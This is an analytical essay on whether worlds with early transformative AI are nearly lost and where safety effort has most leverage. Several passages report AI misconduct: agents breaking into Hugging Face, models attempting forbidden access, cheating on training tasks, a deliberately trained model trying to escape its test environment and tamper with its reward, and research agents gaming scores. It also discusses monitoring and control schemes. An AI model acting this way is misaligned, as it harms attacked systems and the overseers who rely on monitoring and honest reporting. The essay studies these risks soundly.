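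Yudkowsky anticipated this kind of thinking in his 2022 post, where he imagined a reader who wants to act as if a clever but almost certainly misguided scheme will work, because everyone is dead if it doesn't. He called such an assumption a "comfortable improbability". If expected utility ever did justify staking everything on one, he wrote, a person would get to do it exactly once, but he thought that people rarely stop there. When they meet another unpleasant fact, they assume it is false for the same reason. The probabilities multiply, as Coral warned Amber, and the planner ends up planning for a fantasy.

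He also expected the schemes to be worse than they looked. In a field as new and unforgiving as alignment, he thought a scheme that seemed certain to work had perhaps an even chance, and one that seemed to have a 40% chance had none. Desperate schemes also draw resources away from sounder work. He thought the people who survive would mostly be those who kept planning for the world as they saw it, because they would be in a position to use luck that nobody had predicted.

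Ladish agreed that "playing to your outs" could encourage comfortable assumptions and told readers not to make them. He said that someone without any outs should start looking for some rather than take the nearest thing to an out and try to make it work. Several readers doubted that a warning would be enough. One preferred Yudkowsky's phrase because they thought people would misread Ladish's as permission to make such assumptions, however carefully anyone explained the difference.

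The doomed-worlds objection can take exactly the form Yudkowsky criticised, in which we might as well assume that AI arrives later because we are lost if it arrives by 2028. The defence is that later arrival is not very improbable on most forecasts, and that a planner can give early worlds little weight without pretending they won't happen. A planner who ignores a world gives up the leverage available there. In the table above, ignoring the early world loses 3.5% of the total leverage, while planning only for the late world loses 63.5%. So it can be reasonable to ignore early arrival but unreasonable to also assume the longest timeline.

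This defence depends on honest probabilities, and some informal evidence suggests that people distort them when they badly need something to be true. In *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"* (2024), Raemon, who runs planning workshops, described giving alignment researchers a level of the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. Players normally learn the game's rules by experimenting, but the researchers had to write down a complete plan, with a probability for each step, before making a move.

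Three junior researchers each decided that a level was impossible unless some doubtful assumption held, and each gave that assumption a probability of about 70%. They carried out their plans, and the assumptions proved false. They then tried again with new assumptions, giving them about the same probability, although one researcher went down to 60%. All nine predictions were wrong. If the predictions had been independent and each had a 70% chance of being right, the chance of all nine being wrong would have been about one in 50,000.

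A later group, which included more experienced and more pessimistic people, did better. One person found the correct plan on the first attempt, and another failed but had given a suitably low estimate of success. A third gave about even odds of success on each of three attempts and was shaken by how unexpected the errors were.

There were only a handful of players and no comparison group, and the designers of such puzzles try to mislead the player. In one respect, the players had a better excuse than someone planning for AI, because they knew that a solution existed. If they had listed every possible route and ruled out all but one, they could rightly have been confident in the assumption it needed, but they wrongly thought they had listed every route. With AI, nobody knows that there is a solution. A person who sees no way to succeed in 2028 may likewise start to believe that 2034 is more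 probable than the evidence warrants, and then both q and p in the calculation will be wrong in a convenient direction.

### Outs that nobody can list

Joe Collman, a reader of Ladish's post, thought the analogy has a more basic flaw. *Magic* players know what is in their deck, so they can usually work out their outs, but people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe can't. What looks like an out may not be one, and the outs a person can think of may be a small share of those that exist. Someone who sacrifices everything else for a visible out could destroy several others without noticing.

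Another reader pointed out that outs are very hard to identify in even slightly more complicated games. Sometimes the best hope is that the next few turns will be less damaging than expected. A player should then make generally good moves, because gambling on one specific card would give up the chance of an ordinary recovery. A third reader compared the plans they liked best to tidying up a codebase when nobody knows where the bugs are.

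Ladish accepted that finding outs is very hard but said that Yudkowsky's approach faces the same difficulty. He expected that in most worlds where humanity wins, some people will have identified outs and played to them. Even if he is right, the winners might not have been able to pick the right out years in advance, in which case general preparation has an advantage over a plan tied to one course of events. One reader's example of such preparation was coming to terms with the danger early. Good outcomes may depend on an unforeseen opportunity shortly before AI arrives, and people who have already come to terms with the danger will be better able to use it than people who are panicking for the first time.

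Readers also worried that the phrase would encourage rash plans, because someone who believes that everything else is lost can justify almost any gamble. Ladish replied that most violent or wild plans are unlikely to work, and that looking for outs does not justify carrying them out. He thought a bigger part of the problem was that too few people were trying to devise good plans at all. A leading alignment researcher had just told him that constantly hearing that every plan would fail had hurt their motivation.

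Collman answered that it is much easier to devise a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem. Even if the phrase improved most readers' plans, a few bad ones could outweigh the benefit. Ladish agreed that this was a legitimate concern but thought people drawn to destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, citing the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. That example is only partly reassuring, because the cult still killed people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

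A separate difficulty is that even the best out may not be worth taking. In a card game, any win is better than any loss, so the player can ignore everything except winning. Real plans can do harm that matters even if they succeed. As one reader put it, a drastic action that improves the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 2% might be worth a lot of pain, but the trade-off looks different at 0.02%. Someone who asks only which out is best will miss this difference. It matters most in worlds that are nearly lost, where even the best available action may achieve very little.

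One reader imagined a hundred people playing to their outs without shared leadership and expected them to undermine one another's plans. This could easily happen among people preparing for different arrival dates. Someone who expects AI in 2028 might try to strengthen the most careful company so that it stays ahead, while someone planning for 2040 might try to slow every company down. Suppose ten teams each pursue a different out, and each team's side effects cut every other plan's chance of working by a tenth. Because of the other nine teams, whichever plan turns out to matter will have only 39% of the chance it would have had alone.

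By 2023 the phrase "playing to your outs" was common enough that a participant in a discussion of AI governance complained that some people overused it. In the participant's view, these people talked themselves into thinking that beating China might be enough, that alignment might turn out far easier than they had feared, or that they should bet on a clear public warning before it was too late. Yet the same participant asked Nate Soares of MIRI which outs he saw, whatever their absolute probabilities, and what people should do about them. Asking a pessimist what success would look like can still produce useful work, as long as nobody mistakes the answer for a forecast.

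### Working on a necessary part

Ladish's best reply to the charge of wishful thinking was to distinguish comfortable improbabilities from things that have to work if humanity is to avoid extinction. He expected any viable plan to need several things to go right, and he thought someone could legitimately choose one of them and start work even while doubting that the others would go right in time.

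Suppose a plan has three necessary parts, with independent chances of success of 30%, 20% and 10%. The chance that all three succeed is 0.6%. A researcher who raises the last part's chance from 10% to 20% doubles the overall chance to 1.2%, and can pursue that gain without believing that the other two parts will probably succeed. Someone who assumes those parts are in place might do the same work but think it raised the overall chance by ten percentage points, when it actually raised it by 0.6 percentage points.

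The error would matter as soon as the work had side effects. Suppose that strengthening the last part antagonises a government and cuts the first part's chance from 30% to 15%. The overall chance is then back at 0.6%, but a researcher who takes the first part for granted won't notice. In MIRI's dialogue, Amber risks making the same mistake when she looks for small security fixes that won't upset Mr. Topaz, although the whole project depends on his taking security seriously.

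The value of a piece of work also depends on how many routes to success need it. If nearly every route requires some way of checking whether a powerful AI is deceiving its operators, then developing such checks would help in nearly every case that can still be won. If the work helps only when alignment is easy and governments cooperate, its value has to be multiplied by the probability that both conditions hold.

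A plan can rely on AI arriving late or try to delay it. People who try to amplify human intelligence, for example, need AI to arrive late enough for the results to matter, so they have to discount the value of their work by the probability of long timelines. People who try to delay AI are trying to create the extra time. In the three-world example, giving the early world the middle world's prospects would raise its survival chance from 2% to 40%, adding 9.5 percentage points to the overall chance. Even a one-in-ten chance of success would add about one point. The early world has only 3.5% of the leverage when people can make no more than small improvements there, but that figure is a poor guide to the value of an action large enough to change which world they are in.

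## Whether short-timeline worlds are close to lost

The survival chances of 1% or 2% for early worlds in the examples above were assumptions. Premise 1 is that real short-timeline worlds have similarly low chances. Most published arguments support only the weaker claim that early arrival is more dangerous than late arrival, which could be true even if early worlds were not close to lost.

Almost anyone would call a 30% chance of survival terrible, but the slope of the logistic curve at that point is 0.21, or 84% of its maximum. Work that doubled the odds of survival would raise the chance from 30% to 46%, a gain of 16 percentage points. The same work would add 15 points in a later world that started at 60%, and only 2 points in a world that started at 2%. So even if early arrival cuts the chance of survival from 60% to 30%, that is no reason to move effort away from short timelines.

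A reader replying to Ord's *Broad Timelines* counts the higher risk in short-timeline worlds as a reason to work on them, as the firefighting argument does. The reader adds that this depends on how high one thinks the risk is.

### What an early world would lack

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI can do all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls it a rough note and is not very confident in its conclusions. In the 2027 world, it expects few industries apart from software to have adopted AI widely. It also expects no major US government investment in safety research and no binding international agreements on transformative AI. People in AI safety would be fairly rich, because many have invested in AI companies, but they probably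 couldn't spend most of the money effectively in time. By 2035, governments and businesses would have had nearly a decade to get used to AI at least as capable as today's.

Extra years also let the field grow. According to Forethought, the effective altruism community, which has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. Eight years at those rates would increase its resources two- to sixfold. If the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rise in proportion to resources, as they do on one version of the success curve, a sixfold increase would raise a 20% chance of success to 60%, but a 1% chance only to 6%.

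The growth of knowledge might improve the odds more. Eight extra years would bring advances in cybersecurity, mathematics and the study of institutions, perhaps with help from AI about as capable as today's. It is hard to say how much these would help, since some of the most useful ideas may not exist yet.

Forethought also expects the risk to be higher if capabilities rise quickly after AI research is fully automated. It thinks the most workable defences use trusted, weaker AI systems to constrain stronger ones. The weaker systems would help train the stronger ones, monitor their behaviour, protect critical computer systems and contribute to alignment research. These tasks get harder as the capability gap between the weaker and stronger systems widens. A rapid rise would also leave officials and company managers less time to notice a problem and agree on a response.

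### Why early arrival and fast takeoff may go together

Takeoff is the rise from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, though forecasters define its start and end differently. A short wait for transformative AI is distinct from a fast takeoff, but if the two tend to occur together, people in short-timeline worlds have less time both to prepare for takeoff and to react once it begins.

Forethought argues that AI can speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips or expanding chip production. Better software can take effect almost at once, while a new factory takes years to build. AI will probably automate the work that gives quicker results first, so an early takeoff would rely mainly on software and move fast. A later one would be more likely to depend on factories.

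Both dates also depend on how hard AI is to build. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson measured takeoff from when AI could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to when it could do all of them. He argued that if AI that can do all of them is fairly easy to build, it cannot be much harder to build than AI that can do 20%, so takeoff will be quick.

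His numbers show how strong this effect might be. His median estimate was that training the more capable system would take 10^36 arithmetic operations with 2020 algorithms. On that basis, he gave a 25% chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year and a 50% chance of one lasting less than three years. With a median of about 10^31 operations, a hundred thousand times fewer, those chances would rise to about 40% and 70%.

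But Davidson also found an effect in the opposite direction. If the difficulty of full automation is fixed, a slower takeoff means that AI starts helping with research sooner, which brings full automation forward. In his model, shortening takeoff by two years delays full automation by three years. Early arrival therefore suggests a fast takeoff if people are mainly unsure how hard AI is to build, and a slow one if they are mainly unsure how soon partial automation will begin to matter. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly with help from AI, fits a slow takeoff better, because it would mean that partial automation was already making a large difference.

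The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) estimates how the chance of an extremely fast takeoff depends on when advanced AI arrives. Its simulations track how much AI speeds up AI research. In the fastest takeoffs, each doubling of that speed-up would take less than about 70% as long as the one before, even without more computing power. With Lifland's estimates as inputs, 17% of all runs have a takeoff this fast, compared with 35% of runs in which AI can do the work of a company's best programmers, faster and in many copies, by 2027. Early arrival therefore doubles the chance of an extremely fast takeoff in this model, but nearly two-thirds of the early runs still don't have one.

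Part of the link comes from the forecasters' assumption that in runs where AI improves quickly at coding, it also tends to improve quickly at choosing and interpreting experiments. Kokotajlo isn't sure the link is real. He suspects that a late takeoff could be extremely fast, because by then the world will have accumulated vast computing power, and the first methods to succeed may use it wastefully, leaving large gains for the AI to find.

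The link could also fail in an early world. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that shortages of computing power or limits of the current approach might take effect only after AI reaches human level. AI could then arrive early and improve slowly. A few extra years before AI arrives may not make takeoff slower, either. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, told interviewer Patel that he expects AI to fully automate AI research around 2030 or 2031, and to beat all humans on the job probably within a year after that. If he is right, people in some intermediate-timeline worlds would have more time to prepare but still very little time to react.

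The arrival date is also evidence about how AI arrived. Ord would bet that if transformative AI came within two years, it was because a company had recklessly started a process in which AI improved itself. Late arrival may have worrying causes too. One forecaster with short timelines imagined governments banning AI for 15 years after a frightening accident, until North Korea built it. By then AI would be cheaper to build and computing power more plentiful, so takeoff could be faster. This forecaster was fairly confident that early arrival would be very dangerous but very unsure how dangerous late arrival would be. The objection requires confidence about both, since it also depends on premise 3, that some later worlds have middling chances.

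### Reasons to expect early AI to be safer

Forethought's most convincing argument against the view that short-timeline worlds are close to lost is that the current way of building AI may be unusually safe. Companies first train a model on an enormous quantity of human writing, which gives it a deep understanding of human values. They then train it to behave as they want, which that understanding may make relatively easy. Teaching human goals to a system that had learned from scratch by playing a strategy game such as *StarCraft* would probably be much harder. Superintelligence is especially likely to come from the current method if it arrives soon, whereas by 2045 it could easily come from another.

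This argument makes it hard to be confident that early worlds are nearly lost, but it has gaps. An AI can understand human values without being guided by them, and one that understands its trainers well may also be better at telling them what they want to hear. The advantage also may not last through takeoff. Kokotajlo expects new paradigms to begin appearing soon after automation dramatically speeds up research. Developers might begin takeoff with a model trained on human text, end it with a very different system, and have little time to check whether the new system still behaves well.

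If the current method is safe, premise 1 is probably false. Extra researchers would still matter if the method works only when companies use it carefully, or if someone has to make it work for each new generation of AI. After weighing these points, Forethought still thinks the overall risk is quite likely lower on longer timelines.

Early arrival also favours safety researchers because many of them now work at or with the leading companies. Those companies are more likely to adopt their new methods, and researchers can have influence more easily while the field is uncrowded. Forethought expects this influence to shrink over time. Governments may take over the leading projects, and a government project would probably be harder to reach than a company's management. Development may also move to China. One Forethought contributor guessed that the United States has a 95% chance of developing advanced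 AI before China if it arrives in 2027, 80% if it arrives in 2035 and 50% if it arrives in 2045.

This closeness affects both the chance of survival without extra help and how much a researcher can change. A world could be in a bad position because companies haven't yet adopted precautions that researchers inside them could persuade them to adopt. Its low baseline chance of survival would then be a poor guide to what effort can achieve. But access only helps if managers are willing to act on advice that takes time or money to follow, and they may not be if they are racing competitors.

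### When alignment is too hard for any near date

Some people think the problem is so hard that none of these differences matter much. According to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, Nate Soares shares Yudkowsky's view that humanity's present chance of survival is roughly 0%. *P(doom|AGI) is high* goes further and suggests that alignment might be impossible. It cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks a lower intelligence cannot control a higher one indefinitely. The essay acknowledges that this is far from a consensus view and calls for more time.

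These views give premise 1 its strongest support, but they also undermine premise 3. If alignment is impossible, six more years of alignment research won't help, and extra time is valuable only if people use it to decide not to build superintelligence. If alignment is possible but takes several decades, a world where AI arrives in 2034 is in about as bad a position as one where it arrives in 2028.

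The objection holds only if the problem is much too hard to solve in three years but possible to solve in eight. At least one participant in the online debate holds roughly this view. They think success looks extremely hard on timelines under five years, though people should still try, and they see a lot of hope in timelines of five to fifteen years. Adding researchers is unlikely to make that much difference by itself in so few years. A political reaction to AI or a much slower takeoff might, but a little extra time wouldn't guarantee either.

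### What the state of preparation in 2026 can show

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. METR reported in August on how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and OpenAI found in September that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model is harder to monitor. Both bear directly on Forethought's worry, since they are evidence about whether people can rely on monitoring and containing powerful systems. But Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in Claude Opus 5.5 as "low".

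A low rating is a developer's judgement of its own current model. It is weak evidence about a superhuman system in 2028, which might be able to defeat the tests behind the rating. The bad news is also about current systems. A containment failure in 2026 shows that precautions were inadequate then, and it gives people a chance to improve them while the consequences are still limited. Estimating the chance of survival from either kind of evidence requires guessing how much the systems will change and how well people will respond.

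Suppose a person thinks the survival chance in early worlds is equally likely to be 2% or 30%. Then an incident occurs that they consider twice as likely in the 2% case. They should now give that case a probability of two-thirds, which lowers their overall estimate of survival from 16% to 11% and the expected slope of the success curve from 0.115 to 0.083. The incident removes only about a quarter of the leverage, because nearly all the leverage comes from the possibility that survival is at 30%. Several independent incidents of this strength would be needed to justify treating early worlds as lost.

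Existing research suggests that few near-term events would be even that informative. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical to look for questions that might settle their disagreement. In the median pair, their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 differed by 22.7 percentage points. Most of the disagreement was about things that nobody would observe by 2030, and one of the most useful questions that would be answered by then was expected to close the gap by only 1.2 points.

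### Estimates of risk by arrival date

Very few people have published separate estimates of the risk for different arrival dates. Most forecasts cover all dates together, and many cover only extinction, which leaves out a permanent loss of control that people survive. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) is a question open to anyone on the forecasting site Metaculus. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do almost everything people can. By October 2025, 142 forecasters had given a combined estimate of 2%.

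In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The superforecasters' figure more than quadrupled when they assumed that AGI or transformative AI would arrive by 2070. Even then it was very low, and it doesn't distinguish arrival in 2028 from arrival in 2040 or 2065. If these forecasters are right, success is already likely in worlds where AGI arrives early, and more work would raise its chances only slightly.

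One informal online poll, taken before 2025, did ask about separate periods. For each one, it asked how likely an AI-caused existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) would be if AGI arrived then. The respondents were self-selected readers of forums about AI risk and effective altruism. About 40 people answered for each period, not counting duplicate answers from two people who seem to have voted from two accounts. The table gives the median answer and the answers of four well-known respondents, including Katja Grace, who is known for her surveys of AI researchers.

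| Estimated risk if AGI arrives in | 2025–2030 | 2030–2040 | 2040–2060 | After 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median respondent | 72% | 65% | 45% | about 33% |
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Lifland | 60% | 55% | 50% | 45% |
| Greenblatt | 53% | 41% | 30% | 28% |
| Grace | 12% | 11% | 8% | 4% |
| Respondents who gave 95% or more | 6 of 40 | 1 of 41 | 0 of 39 | 0 of 40 |

The poll supports the claim that AGI is more dangerous if it arrives early. The median risk estimate more than halves between the earliest and latest arrival periods, and all four named respondents expect the risk to be lower with later arrival. But the poll doesn't support the claim that early worlds are nearly lost. The median respondent gave a world with AGI before 2030 a 28% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and only six people put the chance at 5% or less.

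Leverage differs little between the two periods for most of the named respondents. Lifland's estimates imply a slope of 0.240 for 2025–2030 and 0.248 for 2030–2040. Greenblatt's and Grace's imply a slightly steeper slope for the earlier period, and only Kokotajlo's imply a clearly steeper one for the later period, by a factor of about two. Averaged over everyone who answered, the slope is 0.14 for the earlier period and 0.17 for the later one, a difference of about a fifth that neglectedness could easily reverse.

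The objection is much stronger for the six most pessimistic respondents, whose combined answers imply a slope about five times as steep for 2030–2040 as for 2025–2030. But one of them, despite thinking early worlds are nearly lost, expects little improvement in the following decade. That respondent put the later risk at 92%, which makes the slope only about twice as steep.

Lifland explained why the date made so little difference to his answers. He gave humanity about a 50% chance overall. Of that, 10 percentage points came from cases where alignment is fairly easy, so the date hardly matters. Another 20 came from cases where people solve alignment through hard technical work, probably with help from weaker AI, and he thought extra time mattered most in these. The last 20 came from cases where coordination or government action also slows development. He was unsure whether later arrival would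 help in those cases, because by then the leading developers might not care about alignment.

The poll is weak evidence. People who worry about AI were more likely to answer, the question didn't define AGI, and at the time Lifland gave only a 9% chance that it would arrive by 2030. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* objects to using such estimates at all. That criticism is a serious problem for premise 1, which requires people to tell a 2% chance of survival from a 20% one, because informed people disagree by far more than that. But doubt about the numbers doesn't support the objection, since a person who can't rule out a 20% chance of survival can't treat a short-timeline world as lost.

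More recently, Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimated the risk of AI takeover based on how seriously people take the problem, without varying the date. The estimates range from 7% in the best-supported case to 75% in the worst, where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. Short-timeline worlds are more likely to resemble the worse cases, since there is less time to win support, but even the worst case leaves a 25% chance of avoiding takeover. In an intermediate case, a small team inside an AI company has minimal support and a limited share of the computing power. Greenblatt treats improving the work of such teams as one of the main priorities.

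## What can still change the outcome when little time is left

Greenblatt prioritizes helping small safety teams inside AI companies, which assumes that such teams can still achieve something in the little time left. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on raising human intelligence through genetic engineering, is much less hopeful. In his *FAQ* (2026) on whether AGI is coming too soon for that work to help, he calls very short timelines "pretty intractable". He argues that if AGI is five years away by default, there are few ways to reach a good outcome unless alignment is easy. He thinks people should still try, but should consider the poor odds when choosing what to work on.

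He thinks alignment is held back by a lack of insight rather than money, and compares it to asking the ancient Greeks to reach the Moon in 15 years. He would prefer to rely on a generation of far more intelligent people, who could solve alignment or find another way through. He accepts that this is almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years. He also says he is collecting arguments for one side, and some of them assume alignment is very hard.

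### Why slow work fails first

Benson-Tilsen's claim is most convincing for serial work, meaning work whose steps must follow one another. Suppose a project has s years of serial steps and w person-years of work that people can share out. With n people it takes at least

s + w/n years.

Suppose a project needs four years of work that must be done in sequence (s) and 20 person-years of work that can be divided among people (w). Five people would need eight years and fifty would need about four years and five months. No number of people could finish in three years, because the sequential work alone takes four. But if s is only three months and w is unchanged, fifty people can finish in under eight months. In a short-timeline world, more money and staff can therefore get the second project finished in time, but not the first.

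Research often needs serial time because researchers have to wait for results. Benson-Tilsen expects methods of raising adult intelligence to take decades to develop, because researchers would need many rounds of experiments that could each take months or years. Children born through genetic engineering would need 15 to 20 years to grow up. Theoretical research is also delayed, though less severely, when one result has to build on another. Adoption takes time too, since a company has to test a new technique and fit it into its training process before the technique protects anyone.

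Work that can produce results quickly mostly uses things that already exist. Whether it can achieve much if advanced AI arrives early depends on how much existing methods, AI labour and political decisions can accomplish.

### Using known methods inside companies

In January 2025, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, asked what a company should do if it expected to build AGI by 2027 and would accept a delay of three months at most. He assumed that there would be no major breakthroughs in alignment and that nobody would be willing to stop racing. In his view, the company must at a minimum ensure that the first AI that greatly speeds up safety research isn't secretly working against its developers and can't be stolen. The company could then have this AI do the equivalent of a century of human safety research in under a year, before building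 anything more capable.

Most of his plan was to apply known ideas more thoroughly: watch AI systems more closely, limit the damage an untrustworthy one could do, test for deception and improve computer security. He gave fundamental research a low priority because he thought waiting for it was too risky. But he doubted that companies could meet the highest security standards within two or three years, and he thought the culture of caution he wanted was probably out of reach.

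Hobbhahn wrote that a plan without his most important measures would very likely end in catastrophe. A reader objected that some of the measures were backups, so leaving one out might do no harm. Hobbhahn conceded that he meant the risk would be higher than humanity should accept, which is a much weaker claim. Premise 1 requires the stronger one, so his plan is a list of useful things to do in an early world, not evidence that such a world is lost.

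Companies have since adopted measures of this kind, sometimes quickly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes changes the company made within weeks of its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had been monitoring the work it considered riskiest, and it now requires monitoring whenever its strongest models use tools during evaluations or reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

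Anthropic made a slower fix before the summer, when its models were learning to cheat on badly designed training tasks and staff could not vet new tasks as fast as colleagues produced them. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company froze changes to these tasks for about a month in April and rebuilt its review process. It flagged problems in more than 10% of the tasks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

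Anthropic also tested whether such repairs matter. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks that models had cheated on or could have. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. So a few weeks of careful but unglamorous work can change how a powerful model behaves, at least in tests.

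OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports another large improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to get into forbidden systems in 56% of tests based on the Hugging Face incident, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never tried. But OpenAI designed these tests after seeing the failure, so they are weak evidence about failures nobody has seen yet. Anthropic has admitted that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as its models later showed.

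This out therefore helps most if alignment is fairly easy and companies are careless, because known precautions could then be enough to change the outcome. It helps little if superhuman AI fails in ways that current methods cannot detect. One more researcher also has less influence than the examples suggest, since OpenAI moved so fast only because of a public accident. Researchers with a tested method ready at that moment could have had far more influence than a month earlier.

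### AI systems that do safety research

Hobbhahn's plan depends on AI doing most of the safety research, and a substantial test of whether it can do this came in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known problems to fix, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the evidence) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The work came from Anthropic and a fellowship programme it runs.

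Five agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one problem at a time for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and used it on a small AI model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result on three to five public benchmarks, and the agents shared their findings before trying again. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that it closed, so going from 40% to 70% earned a score of one half. The researchers combined the scores so that a method got zero overall unless it improved every benchmark result. They also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

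The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. For all ten problems, the top method also improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. In another trial, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the somewhat more capable Opus 4.8. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This trial is closer to what a company would need in a short-timeline world, where a weaker AI would have to help align a stronger one.

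The researchers also asked 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety to propose methods. Each had written a paper on at least one of the problems and could work for up to eight hours on each idea. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

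This comparison favored the agents, because the people could not test an idea and revise it, whereas the agents' figure was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Even if 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the top score would be expected to be more than two and a half standard deviations above the average. Anthropic's summary contrasts the 85% of the deception gap closed by the agents with the 20% closed by people. But the human figure is an average over six proposals, and the agents' best method beat the best human one by only 20%. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest that people should choose the benchmarks, let agents search for promising methods and then refine what the agents find.

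The agents sometimes cheated. A monitoring system flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods, mostly because an agent had resubmitted the same method hoping to score higher by chance. None of the flagged methods became a reported result, though Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

A larger limitation is that somebody had already worked out how to measure all ten problems. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that the decisive parts of alignment research are much harder to check. Nobody can safely release a dangerous AI to see whether it behaves, so researchers have to infer its behavior from indirect tests and combine many pieces of evidence into one estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues think AI agents could make serious mistakes in this work without intending any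 harm. Training on human approval would leave the mistakes that people are least likely to notice.

A shared flaw can weaken combined evidence more than people expect. Suppose a company runs five tests, each with a 20% chance of missing a dangerous system. If the tests are independent, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 times. But if there is a 10% chance that they share a flaw that makes every test fail, they will all miss it at least 10% of the time. AI agents with the same training are especially likely to share such flaws, and using them to produce more research won't necessarily reveal the problem.

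Safety work done by AI weakens the objection considerably if that work is trustworthy. Suppose people complete 1,000 researcher-years of safety work if AI arrives early and 6,000 if it arrives later, and the odds of survival are proportional to total work. If the later world has a 40% chance of survival, the early one has 10%. Now suppose AI adds the equivalent of 30,000 researcher-years in each world just before the critical point. If the later world still has a 40% chance, the early one has 36%, because the later world's extra 5,000 researcher-years of human work are now a small part of the total.

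The same calculation makes ordinary human research less valuable at either date. The most valuable human work would be whatever lets people trust the AI's results, such as better ways to catch its mistakes, but there may be little time for it. Chen and colleagues used half-hour training runs and expect harder problems to appear only when an AI works by itself for days. Each fix would then take longer to test, and alignment might improve more slowly than capabilities, which are easier to measure. Serial time would again be the obstacle, even with plenty of AI researchers.

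### Government action after a shock

A reader of Hobbhahn's plan noticed that it assumes governments will not act in time. The reader thought this assumption reasonable but far from certain, because the US government sometimes changes its priorities abruptly. For example, President Bush signed the Patriot Act, a broad security law, 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

A frightening event can make officials willing to act, and they often turn to proposals that already exist. Drafting a workable law, working out how to verify compliance and earning officials' trust may take years, but passing the law can take weeks. People can do the slow work before the event, and it keeps much of its value if AI arrives later than they feared.

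Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that politics usually moves too slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The events of 2026 are mixed evidence for his view. The summer's security incidents led the heads of several leading companies to ask for slower progress and government help. But Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins".

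A worse event might succeed where these failed. Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months, powerful misaligned agents might hijack large networks of computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Such an event could leave time to respond before any AI was able to take over, though in a fast takeoff that might be only weeks.

Preparation helps only if several things go right. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a shock that leaves enough time, and a 25% chance that the government then acts. Suppose also that preparation raises the chance that the government's action works from 20% to 40%, and that effective action raises an early world's chance of survival from 2% to 40%. Preparation then adds 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 38, or about 0.8 percentage points, to the chance of survival. Doubling the odds of survival directly would add 1.9 points, but that could take a large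 part of the field, while a few dozen people might manage the preparation.

### Why delay is different

All the outs so far try to improve the outcome at a given arrival date. Delay changes the date. If a short-timeline world has survival chance p(early) and a successful delay gives it the prospects of a later world, the value of trying is

r × [p(later) − p(early)],

where r is the chance that the attempt succeeds. The worse the early world's prospects, the larger the difference in brackets, so a large delay is worth most in the worlds where premise 2 leaves other work with the least leverage. The table compares doubling the odds of survival with a delay that gives the world a 40% chance.

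| Early survival chance | Gain from doubling the odds | Gain from a successful delay | Chance of success at which delay is equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 points | 39 points | 2.5% |
| 10% | 8.2 points | 30 points | 27% |
| 20% | 13.3 points | 20 points | 67% |
| 30% | 16.2 points | 10 points | none |

Someone who puts the chance of a good outcome in an early world at 1% should prefer even a one-in-thirty chance of achieving the delay to a certain doubling of that 1%. Someone who puts it at 30% should prefer to improve the early world directly, even if the delay is sure to succeed. A long delay is valuable when early worlds are nearly lost and some later ones are not, which is what premises 1 and 3 of the doomed-worlds objection assume.

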